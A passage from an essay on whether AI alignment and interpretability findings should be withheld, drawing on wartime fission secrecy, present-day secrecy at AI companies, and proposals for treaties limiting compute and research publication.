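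A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Later that year a committee of American physicists arranged for journals to send it sensitive papers before publication, and the journals held many of them back. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption in graphite that was probably impure and got too high a figure. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since cost was also a reason to avoid graphite, but the Germans would have learned from a published American figure that pure graphite worked.

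The two attempts suggest that a voluntary pledge has to include everyone who is close to the same discovery. Szilard's first attempt failed because one good laboratory declined. The second time, there were fewer people to persuade because the war had cut off or recruited many of the scientists, and the committee could stop journals from publishing a paper. AI researchers can put a preprint online in an afternoon, and the people who might make the next discovery work in many countries and at competing companies.

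A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* uses the fission case to argue for a narrower rule. The commenter would withhold a result that someone specifically suspects is dangerous, as the physicists did with their graphite measurement, but sees no reason for general caution about interpretability. The graphite case was unusually clear because the physicists knew what the measurement was for, and it could by itself change how another country designed its reactor. Few findings about neural networks can be applied that directly, though a full account of superposition might be.

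Secrecy had its own dangers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. If well-known interpretability researchers all stopped publishing at once, AI companies could similarly conclude that they had found something important. Klaus Fuchs and others also passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union despite military security, so the model's 20% chance of a leak may be too low for a network that relies on honour.

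The precedent is also a poor match for what most alignment researchers want. The physicists wanted to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, not to stop it for good, and many went on to build it for the Allies. Their aim was closer to the plan Dai attributes to MIRI than to Soares's network. Nobody needed the graphite figure to protect a city from a bomb, so withholding it did the defenders almost no harm. But alignment researchers who withhold an explanation of how networks work may be withholding part of the defence.

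### Secrecy at the AI companies

AI companies now keep much of their research secret, mostly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, the details of its data and how much computing power it had used, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers for six months. This secrecy partly meets Soares's request, since he thought closing direct capabilities research was more urgent than closing interpretability research.

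A company's secrecy differs from closed sharing in the sense used here, because it keeps findings from competitors but not from the company's own developers, who may work down the hall from the interpretability team. It also prevents outside alignment researchers from studying the strongest models in detail. If those researchers publish and the companies don't, information flows mostly to the companies, which can use every public finding without revealing how.

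This secrecy hasn't stopped good designs from spreading either. Moonshot published the design of its hybrid layers and released K3's weights, so anyone who wants an efficient alternative to ordinary attention can start from that work. If an alignment researcher withholds a modest improvement to such a design, someone else will probably publish it soon.

### Limiting research by treaty

Some people want governments to impose limits, since volunteers can only limit themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that it should be illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Such research would undermine a limit on computing power. Suppose inspectors monitor every cluster of more than 1,000 advanced chips. If someone then makes training ten times as efficient, an unmonitored cluster of 100 chips can do what used to take 1,000.

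Researchers at MIRI published a more detailed proposal that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The prohibition depends on what the research could lead to, so calling a project safety research wouldn't exempt it. The Tensor Programs work on tuning large models would probably count as dangerous, and so might an interpretability finding that cut the cost of training.

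Other proposals, including Amodei's for a slowdown, depend on safety research continuing. The Statement on Superintelligence, which many scientists and public figures signed in 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. A few people in a closed network can't create that consensus on their own, because other scientists would have to examine their evidence.

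Governments could try to satisfy both demands by having a committee review risky findings, as the physicists did in 1940, and pass them to licensed safety researchers in several countries. The committee would have as much trouble as anyone else predicting how people might use a finding, and any government on it might keep the best ideas for itself. But if inspectors could prevent large training runs, a published insight would be less likely to bring AGI closer, and even the last missing piece might fall below the one-third threshold in the model. An effective limit on computing power would therefore make it safer to publish much of the research that people now consider keeping secret, except findings that let developers get around the limit.
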